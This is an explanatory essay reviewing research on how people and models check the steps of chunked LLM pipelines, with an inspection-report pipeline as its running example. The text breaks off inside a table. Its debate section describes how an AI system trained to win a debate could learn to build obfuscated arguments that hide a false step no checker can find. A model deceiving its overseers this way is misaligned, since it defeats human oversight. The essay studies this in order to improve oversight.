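Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seem at first to have found the reverse, that structure makes checking worse. They showed 50 participants reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. Participants wrongly reported errors in 7.7 per cent of correct records when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, 19.2 per cent when the model had written a plan and then carried it out, and 20.8 per cent when it had divided the problem into ordered sub-problems. Those who saw an error located it 95.5 per cent of the time in plain text, 57.1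 per cent in plans and 90.5 per cent in sub-problems. Yet participants most often named the sub-problem format as the best for locating errors.

These differences rest on very few answers. Each participant checked one problem for errors and saw it once in each format, so the false-alarm rates correspond to about two mistakes for plain text and five for each of the other two formats. The location rates are also hard to compare. On one of the three sets of problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors in the sub-problem format and one other format, but not in plain text, so the mix of errors differed between formats. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the wording and length changed along with the structure.

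The safest result to take from Lim and colleagues is probably that people's opinion of a format is a poor guide to whether it helps them. The apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues may just reflect the difference between rearranging a finished solution and asking the model for a different one. Someone designing a viewer for the inspection pipeline could reasonably put each row beside its report, but would have to test whether this helped.

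### More trust, or better judgement?

A record of the steps can also persuade people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not check it. High school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered hard maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 participants.

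| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is correct. That conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the rise for wrong answers was about four in 100.

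However, the full reasoning did not help people catch wrong answers, which is the purpose of oversight. The arguments for and against did better, with a drop of about seven points. This suggests adding an inexpensive call to the inspection pipeline for each site near the threshold, to generate arguments that the two faults are the same and that they are different.

People also judged the reasoning by how helpful it felt, with poor results. Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they called the full reasoning helpful and 35.6 per cent when they called it unhelpful. They were right 55.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 66.7 per cent in the second. Confusing reasoning may be a useful warning, but half of all the answers in this experiment were wrong, and suspicion helps less when most answers are right.

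Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested a much larger sample of 800 participants. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The model's reasoning was either sound or contained one planted error. Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3 per cent where it included invented details, but only 39.4 per cent where it left out a necessary step or premise. When the reasoning was sound, they still reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases.

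This matches Ought's experience with missing evidence, and here the participants had the picture and description in front of them. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six vision-language models. In the inspection pipeline, a checker is therefore more likely to notice a row that lists a fault the report doesn't contain than a row that leaves out the cracked seal. Checkers might miss fewer omissions if they read the report and wrote their own list before looking at the row, though none of these studies tried this.

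Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" cut the odds that participants would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording, without changing how much they trusted the system. A table of faults has an advantage here because entries such as "valve corrosion" don't express confidence.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict trusted the system more and reported fewer errors. They interpret this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. That may well be true, but participants answered the question about errors first, so the correlation could also arise because finding an error gave people good reason to agree less and trust the system less.

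Studies of trust also differ in what they count as reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original text was too long for participants to read, so for the longer of the study's two versions, the researchers had a model rewrite it as a first-person narrative with three reasons for the final decision. This narrative is closer to the one-sided argument in Palod and colleagues' experiment than to a record of intermediate outputs. Such results are a reason for caution about polished explanations, but they apply less directly to a trace whose rows a reader can compare with a source.

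### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

A pipeline's designer chooses what counts as a step, and this choice might affect how well people can check the pipeline. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) claims to have evidence that it does. Its auditing system divides a model's reasoning into five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and records how the segments depend on each other. It sends each segment to a computer program, a language model or a person, depending on the segment's difficulty, and combines their votes.

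In Huang and colleagues' human experiment, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited reasoning about ten school arithmetic problems. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for people auditing without the system and 0.89 for the full system. Three simpler ways of dividing the text (random segments, two-sentence segments and segments of five to seven sentences) each scored 0.40. Huang and colleagues take these results as validation of their hierarchical method.

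The comparison does not support that for human auditors. According to the paper, the three simpler versions all used one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, whereas the full system combined people, models and programs. The drop from 0.89 to 0.40 may therefore be due to the auditors rather than the segments. Single language models given the whole text scored between 0.30 and 0.50, so 0.40 is about what a model would get without segments. Three very different segmentations also produced the same score, which suggests that ten problems were too few to tell them apart. The difference between 0.77 and 0.89 may also be due to the auditors, because the full system added other auditors as well as changing the segments.

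Huang and colleagues estimate that 70 to 85 per cent of the steps in model reasoning are correct, so a careless auditor who approves everything will look fairly accurate. They make the useful suggestion of exposing such auditors by mixing in segments with known errors, from obvious contradictions to a changed sign or a confusion of units.

The inspection company could measure its own detection rate the same way, by corrupting 20 rows of a test table and giving it to the usual checker. If the checker finds 14, the detection rate for errors of that kind is roughly 70 per cent, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, since people often miss them. The company would learn more about its own checkers from this test than from any of the published studies, most of which used problems with fewer than eight steps. It is also unclear whether anyone can stay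 attentive through hundreds of steps.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A careful reader could recognise each of the planted errors discussed so far on reaching it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) describes a harder case, in which a long argument is wrong but no checker can point to the faulty step.

The problem came up in work on debate, a proposal from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Debate offers a way to check an argument that is too long for the judge to read. If one debater takes a false step, the other should point to it, and the judge needs to examine only that step, but this works only if the honest debater can find it.

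Suppose, for example, a debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. The debater splits this into many smaller claims that the number has no factor within a certain range, and splits those again until each is small enough to check. A standard test can quickly show that the number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. The opponent then knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false, but finding it could take too long on any existing computer.

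The judge now cannot settle the dispute, because the opponent cannot name a bad step and there is no time to check them all. The judge also cannot rely on the opponent's claim that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, sound argument. If one step in 100 is false and nobody knows which, each step is 99 per cent likely to be true. A checker could reasonably approve any one of them, and the conclusion would still be false.

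An obfuscated argument does contain a false step, which distinguishes it from an error that no single step contains. It is also different from carelessness, and a better display would not help. In debate, a system trained to win may learn to produce such arguments on purpose. Nothing in an ordinary pipeline rewards the leaf calls for doing so. The inspection table is long but not obfuscated, since anyone can settle a doubtful row by rereading one report. The risk would be more serious if a system designed its own decomposition and was rewarded for convincing a checker, especially if the steps were judgements, such as how likely it was that poor maintenance had caused each fault.

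Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, and the debaters repeat this process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge.

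Letting the estimator assign probabilities to sub-claims removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. The estimator can rate each of 100 doubtful sub-claims 99 per cent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, so the estimator has expressed serious doubt about the conclusion without finding the error. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to its opponent's.

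The proof's main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be true fails this requirement, because raising the probability of each step from 99 to 100 per cent raises that of the conclusion from 37 to 100 per cent. An honest prover with a sound argument of that form would struggle too, and would need a more stable argument for the same conclusion, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest questions correctly, which Ought's participants often failed to do. Finally, it concerns idealised debaters and does not show that training would produce them.

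Stability is useful even without a debate. The exact count of 17 sites is fragile because a single wrong row can change it. The claim that at least ten sites have a recurring fault is much more stable, since it would hold even if seven of the 17 were mistakes. If the company only needs to know whether the problem is common enough to justify a repair programme, it could ask that instead of asking for an exact count. A checker who misses a few bad rows would then be less likely to approve a wrong answer.

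## Can every step pass inspection while the whole answer is wrong?

Every step can pass inspection while the whole answer is wrong, as the example of the pump with two names showed. Unlike an obfuscated argument, such a case contains no false step to find. The relevant facts may lie outside each call's input or be lost gradually between calls. The fullest account of this problem comes from an early attempt to apply factored cognition to whole novels.

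### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train a model on a task that takes people too long to judge, and they chose summarizing books. They described their method as a form of Christiano's amplification in which a fixed program decides how to split the work. Their models were versions of GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at once.

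The program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The same model then merged these summaries level by level, combining 10 to 13 at a time at the first level. An average book needed about 200 calls to summarise passages and 20 first-level merges, usually followed by two more levels of merging. Each call also received as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, so a passage from the middle of a book came with some background.

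Labellers trained the model on single tasks from this tree by writing summaries for it to imitate and comparing pairs of its own summaries. The comparisons provided the reward for further training. Labellers judged each summary only against the model's direct input, which for a merge was the lower-level summaries, not the pages they described.

This greatly reduced the time needed for supervision. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task from the tree took. In the time needed to produce 100,000 labels on the tree, labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

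The saving applies to training, where labellers can work on a sample of tasks. Someone verifying one particular summary does not get the same saving. Labellers took about four minutes to read a passage and compare two summaries of it. At that pace, checking all 200 leaf calls would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and summarising it.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 per cent, but its average was well below that of the human summaries. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

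The whole-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the final summary reflects errors from every level below it. Those errors probably explain much of the gap, but the standard of judgement also changed, because raters who had read the book could see omissions that labellers could not see when they approved the individual steps. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

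The summaries also varied considerably when the program moved the boundaries between passages. This suggests that rerunning any pipeline with different boundaries is an easy way to check it. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, although matching answers could share the same mistake.

### A request for a dance

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The leaf call's input did not include the rest of the chapter, and it summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

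A labeller checking this leaf call would have seen the same passage and could reasonably have approved the summary. One level up, a labeller would have compared the merged summary with the leaf summaries and found that it repeated them accurately. Wu and colleagues note that a reader with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text, but here that text seems to confirm the mistake. To catch it, the reader would have to read past the end of the passage or notice that a neighbouring summary describes a ball. Anyone who had read the chapter would see the mistake at once, but the method was meant to make reading the chapter unnecessary.

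This is therefore a global error, even though a single leaf call made it. Other leaf errors are local. One labeller noticed that a summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, mentioned characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. If a leaf call added those names, a labeller who saw only the passage could have caught the error.

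Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a novel builds up love or resentment through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor for its chapter summary, so the final summary misses a prominent theme even though no call has made a mistake. Checking could make this worse, because the labelling guidelines penalised summaries that included small details gratuitously, and a labeller who followed them carefully would have helped to remove the evidence of the theme.

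One remedy is to tell the leaf calls what to look for. Wu and colleagues tried this with 100 questions about books and film scripts, adding the question to every prompt in the tree. They judged that the resulting text correctly answered 29 of them, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The program then has to rerun the whole tree for each new question. The inspection pipeline already tells its leaf calls to look for faults, but this helps only if the designer knows in advance which details will matter.

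### How the inspection count could go wrong

The book summariser had problems with missing context, information lost in merging, and related passages that never appeared together in one call. Each of these problems could also affect the inspection pipeline.

| Problem | Example | What a checker sees by comparing each step with its input |
|---|---|---|
| A leaf call lacks context | A report says the seal is "as on the last visit", when it was cracked, and the row lists no seal fault | A row that fits its report, and at most an odd phrase |
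| A merge step loses or distorts something | The matching step treats a worn seal and a missing seal as the same fault | The mistake, with only the table open |
| No call sees the relevant pieces together | Pressure at one site falls slightly over five visits but stays within limits each time, so no row lists a fault | Nothing |

Checking each step works well only for the merging mistake. The company could also make that mistake less likely by matching rows with code. For the seal, the program could give each leaf call the previous report from the same site. The falling pressure is harder to deal with because the leaf calls correctly left it out, just as they correctly listed only the faults when one pump had two names.

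Models can now take far more than 2,048 tokens, so the company could also give each leaf call every report for one site. The call could then detect the falling pressure and identify the two pump names as the same pump. But each row would be harder to check. With five reports per site, checking a row would take about half an hour instead of six minutes. Dividing the work by site would also miss any relation between sites, such as a faulty batch of valves that one supplier had delivered to ten of them.

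The best place to cut therefore depends on the question. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* similarly concludes that a weaker model working on chunks can be more accurate than a stronger one that reads everything in a single call, if the model's errors grow faster than linearly with input length and the chunks don't depend too heavily on each other. Global errors are a reason to choose the division carefully, but they may still be less serious than the mistakes a model makes when it reads everything at once.

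Which reports an engineer checks also matters. Comparing 50 random rows with their reports takes about five hours. Reading all 50 reports from ten sites takes about as long, but lets the engineer see the pressure falling and recognise that two names refer to one pump.

### Carrying source passages upward

A merge step can make an earlier mistake worse. If a leaf summary contains an invented event, the next call cannot distinguish it from a real one and may give it more prominence or connect it to other events. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify invented content in this way. They tested whether passing some of the original text up the tree helps.

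The experiments used 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging about 133,000. Experts had written a summary of each. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the pipelines worked on chunks of 8,000 tokens.

Ou and Lapata chose the source passages in three ways. They used a separate program to extract important sentences, used a search tool to retrieve passages that resembled the intermediate summary, or had the model cite passages in its summary and kept those it cited most. The merge step received the passages either alongside the summaries or in place of them, which gave six variants. The table shows three of these for the larger model. AlignScore measures how well the summary agrees with the source. PRISMA breaks the model's summary and the expert's summary into single facts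 and measures how well the two sets match.

| What the model received | Court cases: AlignScore | Court cases: PRISMA | Books: AlignScore | Books: PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document in one call, cut to fit | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Summaries only (plain merging) | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Summaries with extracted sentences | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Extracted sentences only | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
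| Cited passages only | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Replacing the summaries with cited passages gave the best agreement with the source in both collections and the worst match with the experts' summaries of the books. Ou and Lapata read the outputs of the replacement methods and found that these often dwelt on casual dialogue or scene descriptions and missed more important events. Every sentence of such a summary can agree with the book while the summary as a whole is a poor account of it, and a checker who tests only for agreement with the source would prefer it.

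Adding extracted sentences to the summaries worked best overall, but the evidence that this improved faithfulness is fairly thin. AlignScore rose by 2.7 points for court cases and 0.7 for books, while SummaC, another measure of agreement with the source, fell slightly for both. The PRISMA gains were clearer, but that score also depends on covering the right events. Ou and Lapata checked individual claims for one novel and found that 72.7 per cent were correct with the added sentences and 59.1 per cent with plain merging. Those percentages match 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be only three claims. They acknowledge that a check on one book is limited.

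The results also don't show that merging beats a single long-context call that receives the whole document. The models could take at most 128,000 tokens, less than the average document length in either collection, so the single call often received an incomplete text.

The main benefit for a checker is that part of the source now appears beside the merge step's output. If a summary includes an invented event and one of the passages contradicts it, the checker can find the error by inspecting that step alone. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which assigns a separate agent to each document, uses Ou and Lapata's approach to merge the agents' findings. *TreeReader* (2025) applies a related idea to academic papers, producing layered summaries and showing the source of each key point when the reader hovers over it.

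The benefit depends on which passages the pipeline carries upward. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, the sentence about the heroine's hand would only make the marriage more convincing. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a pipeline that links every sentence of a summary to at least one passage, but notes that the passage may not support the sentence. One error it lists occurs when the pipeline groups claims that are not equivalent, so a citation leads to a source that contains a slightly different claim.

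In the inspection pipeline, code could copy the sentence that reports each fault into the table. This would help a checker confirm a leak without opening the report. But the checker would not learn from it that pump 2 is the north pump, because that fact is in the site description, which the code would not copy. If a model did the matching, the rows alone would no longer determine the count.

### When correct facts don't combine

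A single call can also give a wrong answer to a question even when the model can answer each part correctly. A model may correctly name the director of *Jaws* and, asked separately, give that person's birth year, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Press and colleagues (2022) named this failure the compositionality gap and documented it in GPT-3 models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found the gap in newer models and defines it exactly. Let f(x) be the director of film x, and g(y) the birth year of person y. The gap is the proportion of examples in which the model gets from x to f(x), and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails to get from x to g(f(x)).

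According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internal layers show that a model can retrieve the linking fact, here the director, but often fails to use it in later layers, so a missing fact doesn't fully explain the error. In a single call without written reasoning, a checker can't see whether the model failed in this way.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off, after confirming that a model knew each fact separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly combined two facts from memory only 37 to 64 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names and mixing in 16 irrelevant chains of facts, all three succeeded every time. With three facts they still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, but with six the best model succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the other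 two did no better than chance.

These results favour pipelines in one respect, because a leaf call writes its finding down and the merge step receives it in the prompt instead of having to recall it. But correct findings in the prompt do not guarantee a correct answer, especially when the merge step has to combine many of them. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but counted its direct neighbours correctly only 43 to 69 per cent of the time.

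A model that counts sites from 200 correct rows without reasoning first could fail in the same way. The study did not test models with reasoning on, which may do much better.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that search for evidence in several rounds to answer scientific questions. On average, 87.3 per cent of wrong answers came after the system had found the correct evidence for the final answer, so someone who checked only whether the system had found that evidence would have missed most of the errors.

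### Can most problems be divided at all?

Some critics think these failures are to be expected because people are bad at dividing intellectual work. In their view, large organisations struggle even when the staff are honest and share a goal, because work can rarely be divided so that each person can do their part without knowing much about the rest. For example, a lawyer can write a contract for a business owner, but an owner who also knew contract law would probably write a better one, because much of what matters about the business is hard to pass on.

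The critics also point to an experiment in which Ought had people take turns at a programming puzzle, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. The critics say people spent much of their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. That person worked roughly the way a single long-context call does.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of one model, unlike a company's staff, have no rival interests, and that a developer who works out a good procedure once can give it to every copy. They add that Ought deliberately chose hard tests, so failure there doesn't rule out success on easier problems. These are reasonable replies to the argument about coordination, but they don't solve the problem of missing context, because if two hundred identical calls each read one report, none of them will detect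 that the pressure is falling.

A better answer is to narrow the claim. The critics accept that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. They object to plans that rely on dividing almost any problem, including all the sub-problems that arise, since a single one that can't be divided well could defeat the whole plan. This is a serious difficulty for factored cognition as a general method of overseeing AI. But a company counting recurring faults needs only one division that suits its question, and it can test a proposed division against a hand count at a few sites.

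That test is harder to run for the forecasts and policy decisions Ought had in mind, where there may be no equivalent of reading the whole book. Without one, a checker who approved every step would have much less reason to trust the conclusion.

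## Do single long-context answers hide errors that chunking would expose?

A single long-context call might make more errors than a chunked pipeline, or its errors might be harder to see. These are separate claims, because a single call could make fewer errors and still be worse for oversight if nobody could find them.

The first claim is not true in general. *ChunkRank* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same documents in chunks and in a single call. In the chunked version, a program kept the first non-empty answer. When one passage was enough to answer the question, the two methods were about equal. On two sets of questions, the chunked version matched the correct answer exactly 36.0 and 59.0 per cent of the time, and the single call 35.0 and 57.0 per cent. When a question needed facts from several places, the single call scored 55.1 per cent and the chunked version 34.6. Keeping only the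 first answer prevents the program from combining facts, so a better pipeline might close much of that gap. These scores measure only how often each method was wrong, not what kinds of mistakes it made or whether a reader could have spotted them.

### A mistake that leaves no text

Omissions are harder to catch than invented faults because they leave nothing in the answer for a checker to look up. If a single call skips 30 of the 200 inspection reports, its answer can read just as well as one based on all 200.

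Models also struggle to spot omissions when they act as the checker. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models they tested this way scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes.

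Fu and colleagues then marked every gap with "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. The researchers suspect that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular parts of its input, cannot target missing text. The models date from early 2025 and the deletions were simple, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The marker's effect is more relevant here because an empty table row also shows where something is missing.

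A more recent study tested a realistic checking task. Some doctors use AI tools to draft notes from recordings of their consultations, and three published audits attributed between 54 and 86.3 per cent of the errors in such notes to omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether model judges could find these errors by comparing a note with the transcript. They removed one fact from a note in 293 cases and added or altered something in another 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than an intact copy, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Neither rewording the instructions nor asking the judge eight times helped enough to make any version usable.

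Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. A pipeline that did this in separate calls caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the intact ones. A single call given the same procedure in its prompt caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both missed most of the flawed notes, and neither worked when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

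The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, though the results don't favor the company's own judge, which scored 0.518 on omissions. The more important limitation is that the eight judges ran without reasoning. The prompt used in the successful single call had also performed poorly until Fox and colleagues let the model reason.

It is less clear that omissions are harder to notice than other errors. Park and colleagues' participants reported far fewer omissions than contradictions or inventions. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either kind. Perhaps the doctors did no worse on omissions because they knew from their training what a complete message should contain, which a lay participant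 would not know.

### What a row for every report proves

In the inspection pipeline, the program can count the rows that come back. If call 143 fails, row 143 is missing or blank, so a checker can confirm in seconds that every report produced an output. Nobody can make that check when a single long-context call returns a paragraph that ends with the number 17.

"No faults" in the row may mean that the inspector recorded none, that the scan was illegible, or that the model overlooked the cracked seal. The company could identify illegible scans by having leaf calls return a different entry for text they cannot read. Someone would still have to open the report to tell the other two cases apart.

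One partial remedy is to fix the columns in advance. If every row must describe the seals, valves and pumps, a model that overlooks the crack has to write something like "no fault" under seals. This turns the omission into a false statement, which a checker can compare with the report. The method resembles the procedure that helped Fox and colleagues, because it replaces an open question about what is missing with a closed question about each item.

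Fixed columns cover only what their designer thought of. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a study of legal case summaries, used an expert-designed checklist of 26 items and found that 78 per cent of expert-written summaries contained facts outside it, with an average of 6.8 such facts. In the inspection example, the slow fall in pressure would still have no column.

A single call could fill in the same table, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest that the list itself may matter more than separate calls. But rows from a single call are weaker evidence that the model processed every report. In the pipeline, the model's input contains only report 143 when it writes row 143. In a single call, the model also has the other 199 reports and the 142 rows it has already written, so it could fill in row 143 by following the pattern of the earlier rows. A program that counts rows would not detect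 this, because it would find 200 either way.

### Checking summaries against books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed human study of such errors. Checking a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, so the researchers recruited 14 people who had already read recent fiction for pleasure. The 26 books were published in 2023 and 2024, averaged 121,000 tokens, and were new enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five systems summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. An annotator labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons and, where possible, quoted the book.

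Annotators spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of one book, or roughly five and a half minutes per claim, even though they already knew the story. They received $200 for the work.

| System | Tokens per chunk | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65.4% |
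| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52.0% |

The researchers analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims in more detail. Most misdescribed an event (31.5 per cent) or the state of a character or relationship (38.6 per cent). Fewer concerned causes, characters' thoughts and feelings, or general features of the book, such as whether its story was linear. One summary described a father pressing his son to join the family business, but in the book he bribed people to get the son his dream job.

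Only 36.8 per cent of these claims contradicted something the book stated directly. Another 50.2 per cent required indirect reasoning to refute, so a checker searching the text would often find no single sentence that disproved the claim. Some annotators also struggled to find evidence for broad claims, and one said that an accurate citation would be the whole book.

Automatic checking worked poorly too. Kim and colleagues tested several methods on 723 claims about seven of the books, of which 69 were unfaithful. The best method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time, had an F1 score of 95.5 on faithful claims but only 58.2 on unfaithful ones. If it missed as many unfaithful claims as it raised false alarms, it missed about 29 of the 69. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 with the entire book and 25.9 with only the quotations that annotators had chosen as evidence. These models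 date from early 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

None of these claim-by-claim checks could find an omission, because the claims came from the summary. Annotators identified omissions only in their comments on each summary as a whole. Depending on the system, 33.3 to 65.4 per cent of summaries left out key events, and 16.7 to 38.5 per cent left out significant details. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23.1 per cent of their summaries. The true rates may be higher, since annotators did not list every omission.

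The two systems with the largest chunks, which often received the whole book at once, also tended to dwell on the ending and neglect the beginning. Annotators saw this in at least 20 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested six models on book summaries and found a different weakness. The models were worse at including fine details than main points, and they included up to 10 percentage points fewer of the details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end. Someone who had not read the book could not detect either problem from the summary.

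In the table, Claude 3 Opus had the most faithful claims and the fewest complaints about omissions, and most of the books would have fitted into one of its chunks. This isn't clear evidence for large chunks or single calls, because all five systems used hierarchical merging and each combined a different model with its chunk size, so the study can't separate the effect of chunk size from that of the model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the most closely related pair, had almost equal shares of faithful claims, but annotators criticised 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's 26 summaries for omissions, compared with 17 for GPT-4. A difference of four summaries between two different models is weak evidence that larger chunks hide more errors.

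Kim and colleagues also asked annotators to judge the final summaries, not the intermediate ones. *FABLES* therefore shows that such errors are common and expensive to find, but not whether a trace would have made them easier to see.

### Do smaller pieces change the kind of error?

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on summaries of 100 US civil rights cases, with files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used the 26-item checklist to compare each summary with an expert's. Ten of the 12 models had higher precision (the share of a summary's information that matched the expert's) than recall (the share of the expert's information that the summary included). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6 per cent and a recall of 55.3 per cent. A true detail that the expert left out also lowers precision, so low precision doesn't always mean that a summary contains false statements.

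Settlements were among the worst omissions. The terms of a settlement appeared in eight of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0 and 0.12 out of 1 on the three items about settlements. Since most cases in the collection had not settled, a summary that mentions no settlement looks normal, and a reader might not notice the omission.

The researchers also had models read the files in chunks of 16,000 tokens and update a checklist as they went. Recall averaged 28.2 points higher than in the summaries from the five best commercial models. This comparison of chunked and single-call processing is unfair because the models differed and one method filled in a checklist while the other wrote a summary, which has to leave things out. On long cases, most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts averaged about 1,200.

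When both methods extracted checklist items, GPT-4.1 with the whole file in its prompt scored 46.9 on the overall measure, and the best chunked system, using the smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 38.8. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong entries that carried over from one chunk to the next. The models differ here too, but the chunked system's errors were largely false entries, which may be easier to check than omissions because someone can look up each one.

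The closest thing to a same-model comparison comes from computer security. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on test machines and asked models to find them in the system logs. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 log lines per chunk, and a program joined the outputs without a further model call. They estimated that 400 lines came to 100,000 to 128,000 tokens, so even the smallest chunks were large.

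The table below adds up the results of three tasks with five attacks each. The model had to find methods an attacker had set up to keep access to a machine, connections used to take control of other machines, and thefts of data.

| Lines per chunk | Flash: attacks missed, of 15 | Flash: false alarms | Pro: attacks missed, of 15 | Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 38 | 4 | 46 |
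| 400 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 35 |
| 800 | 4 | 23 | 3 | 28 |
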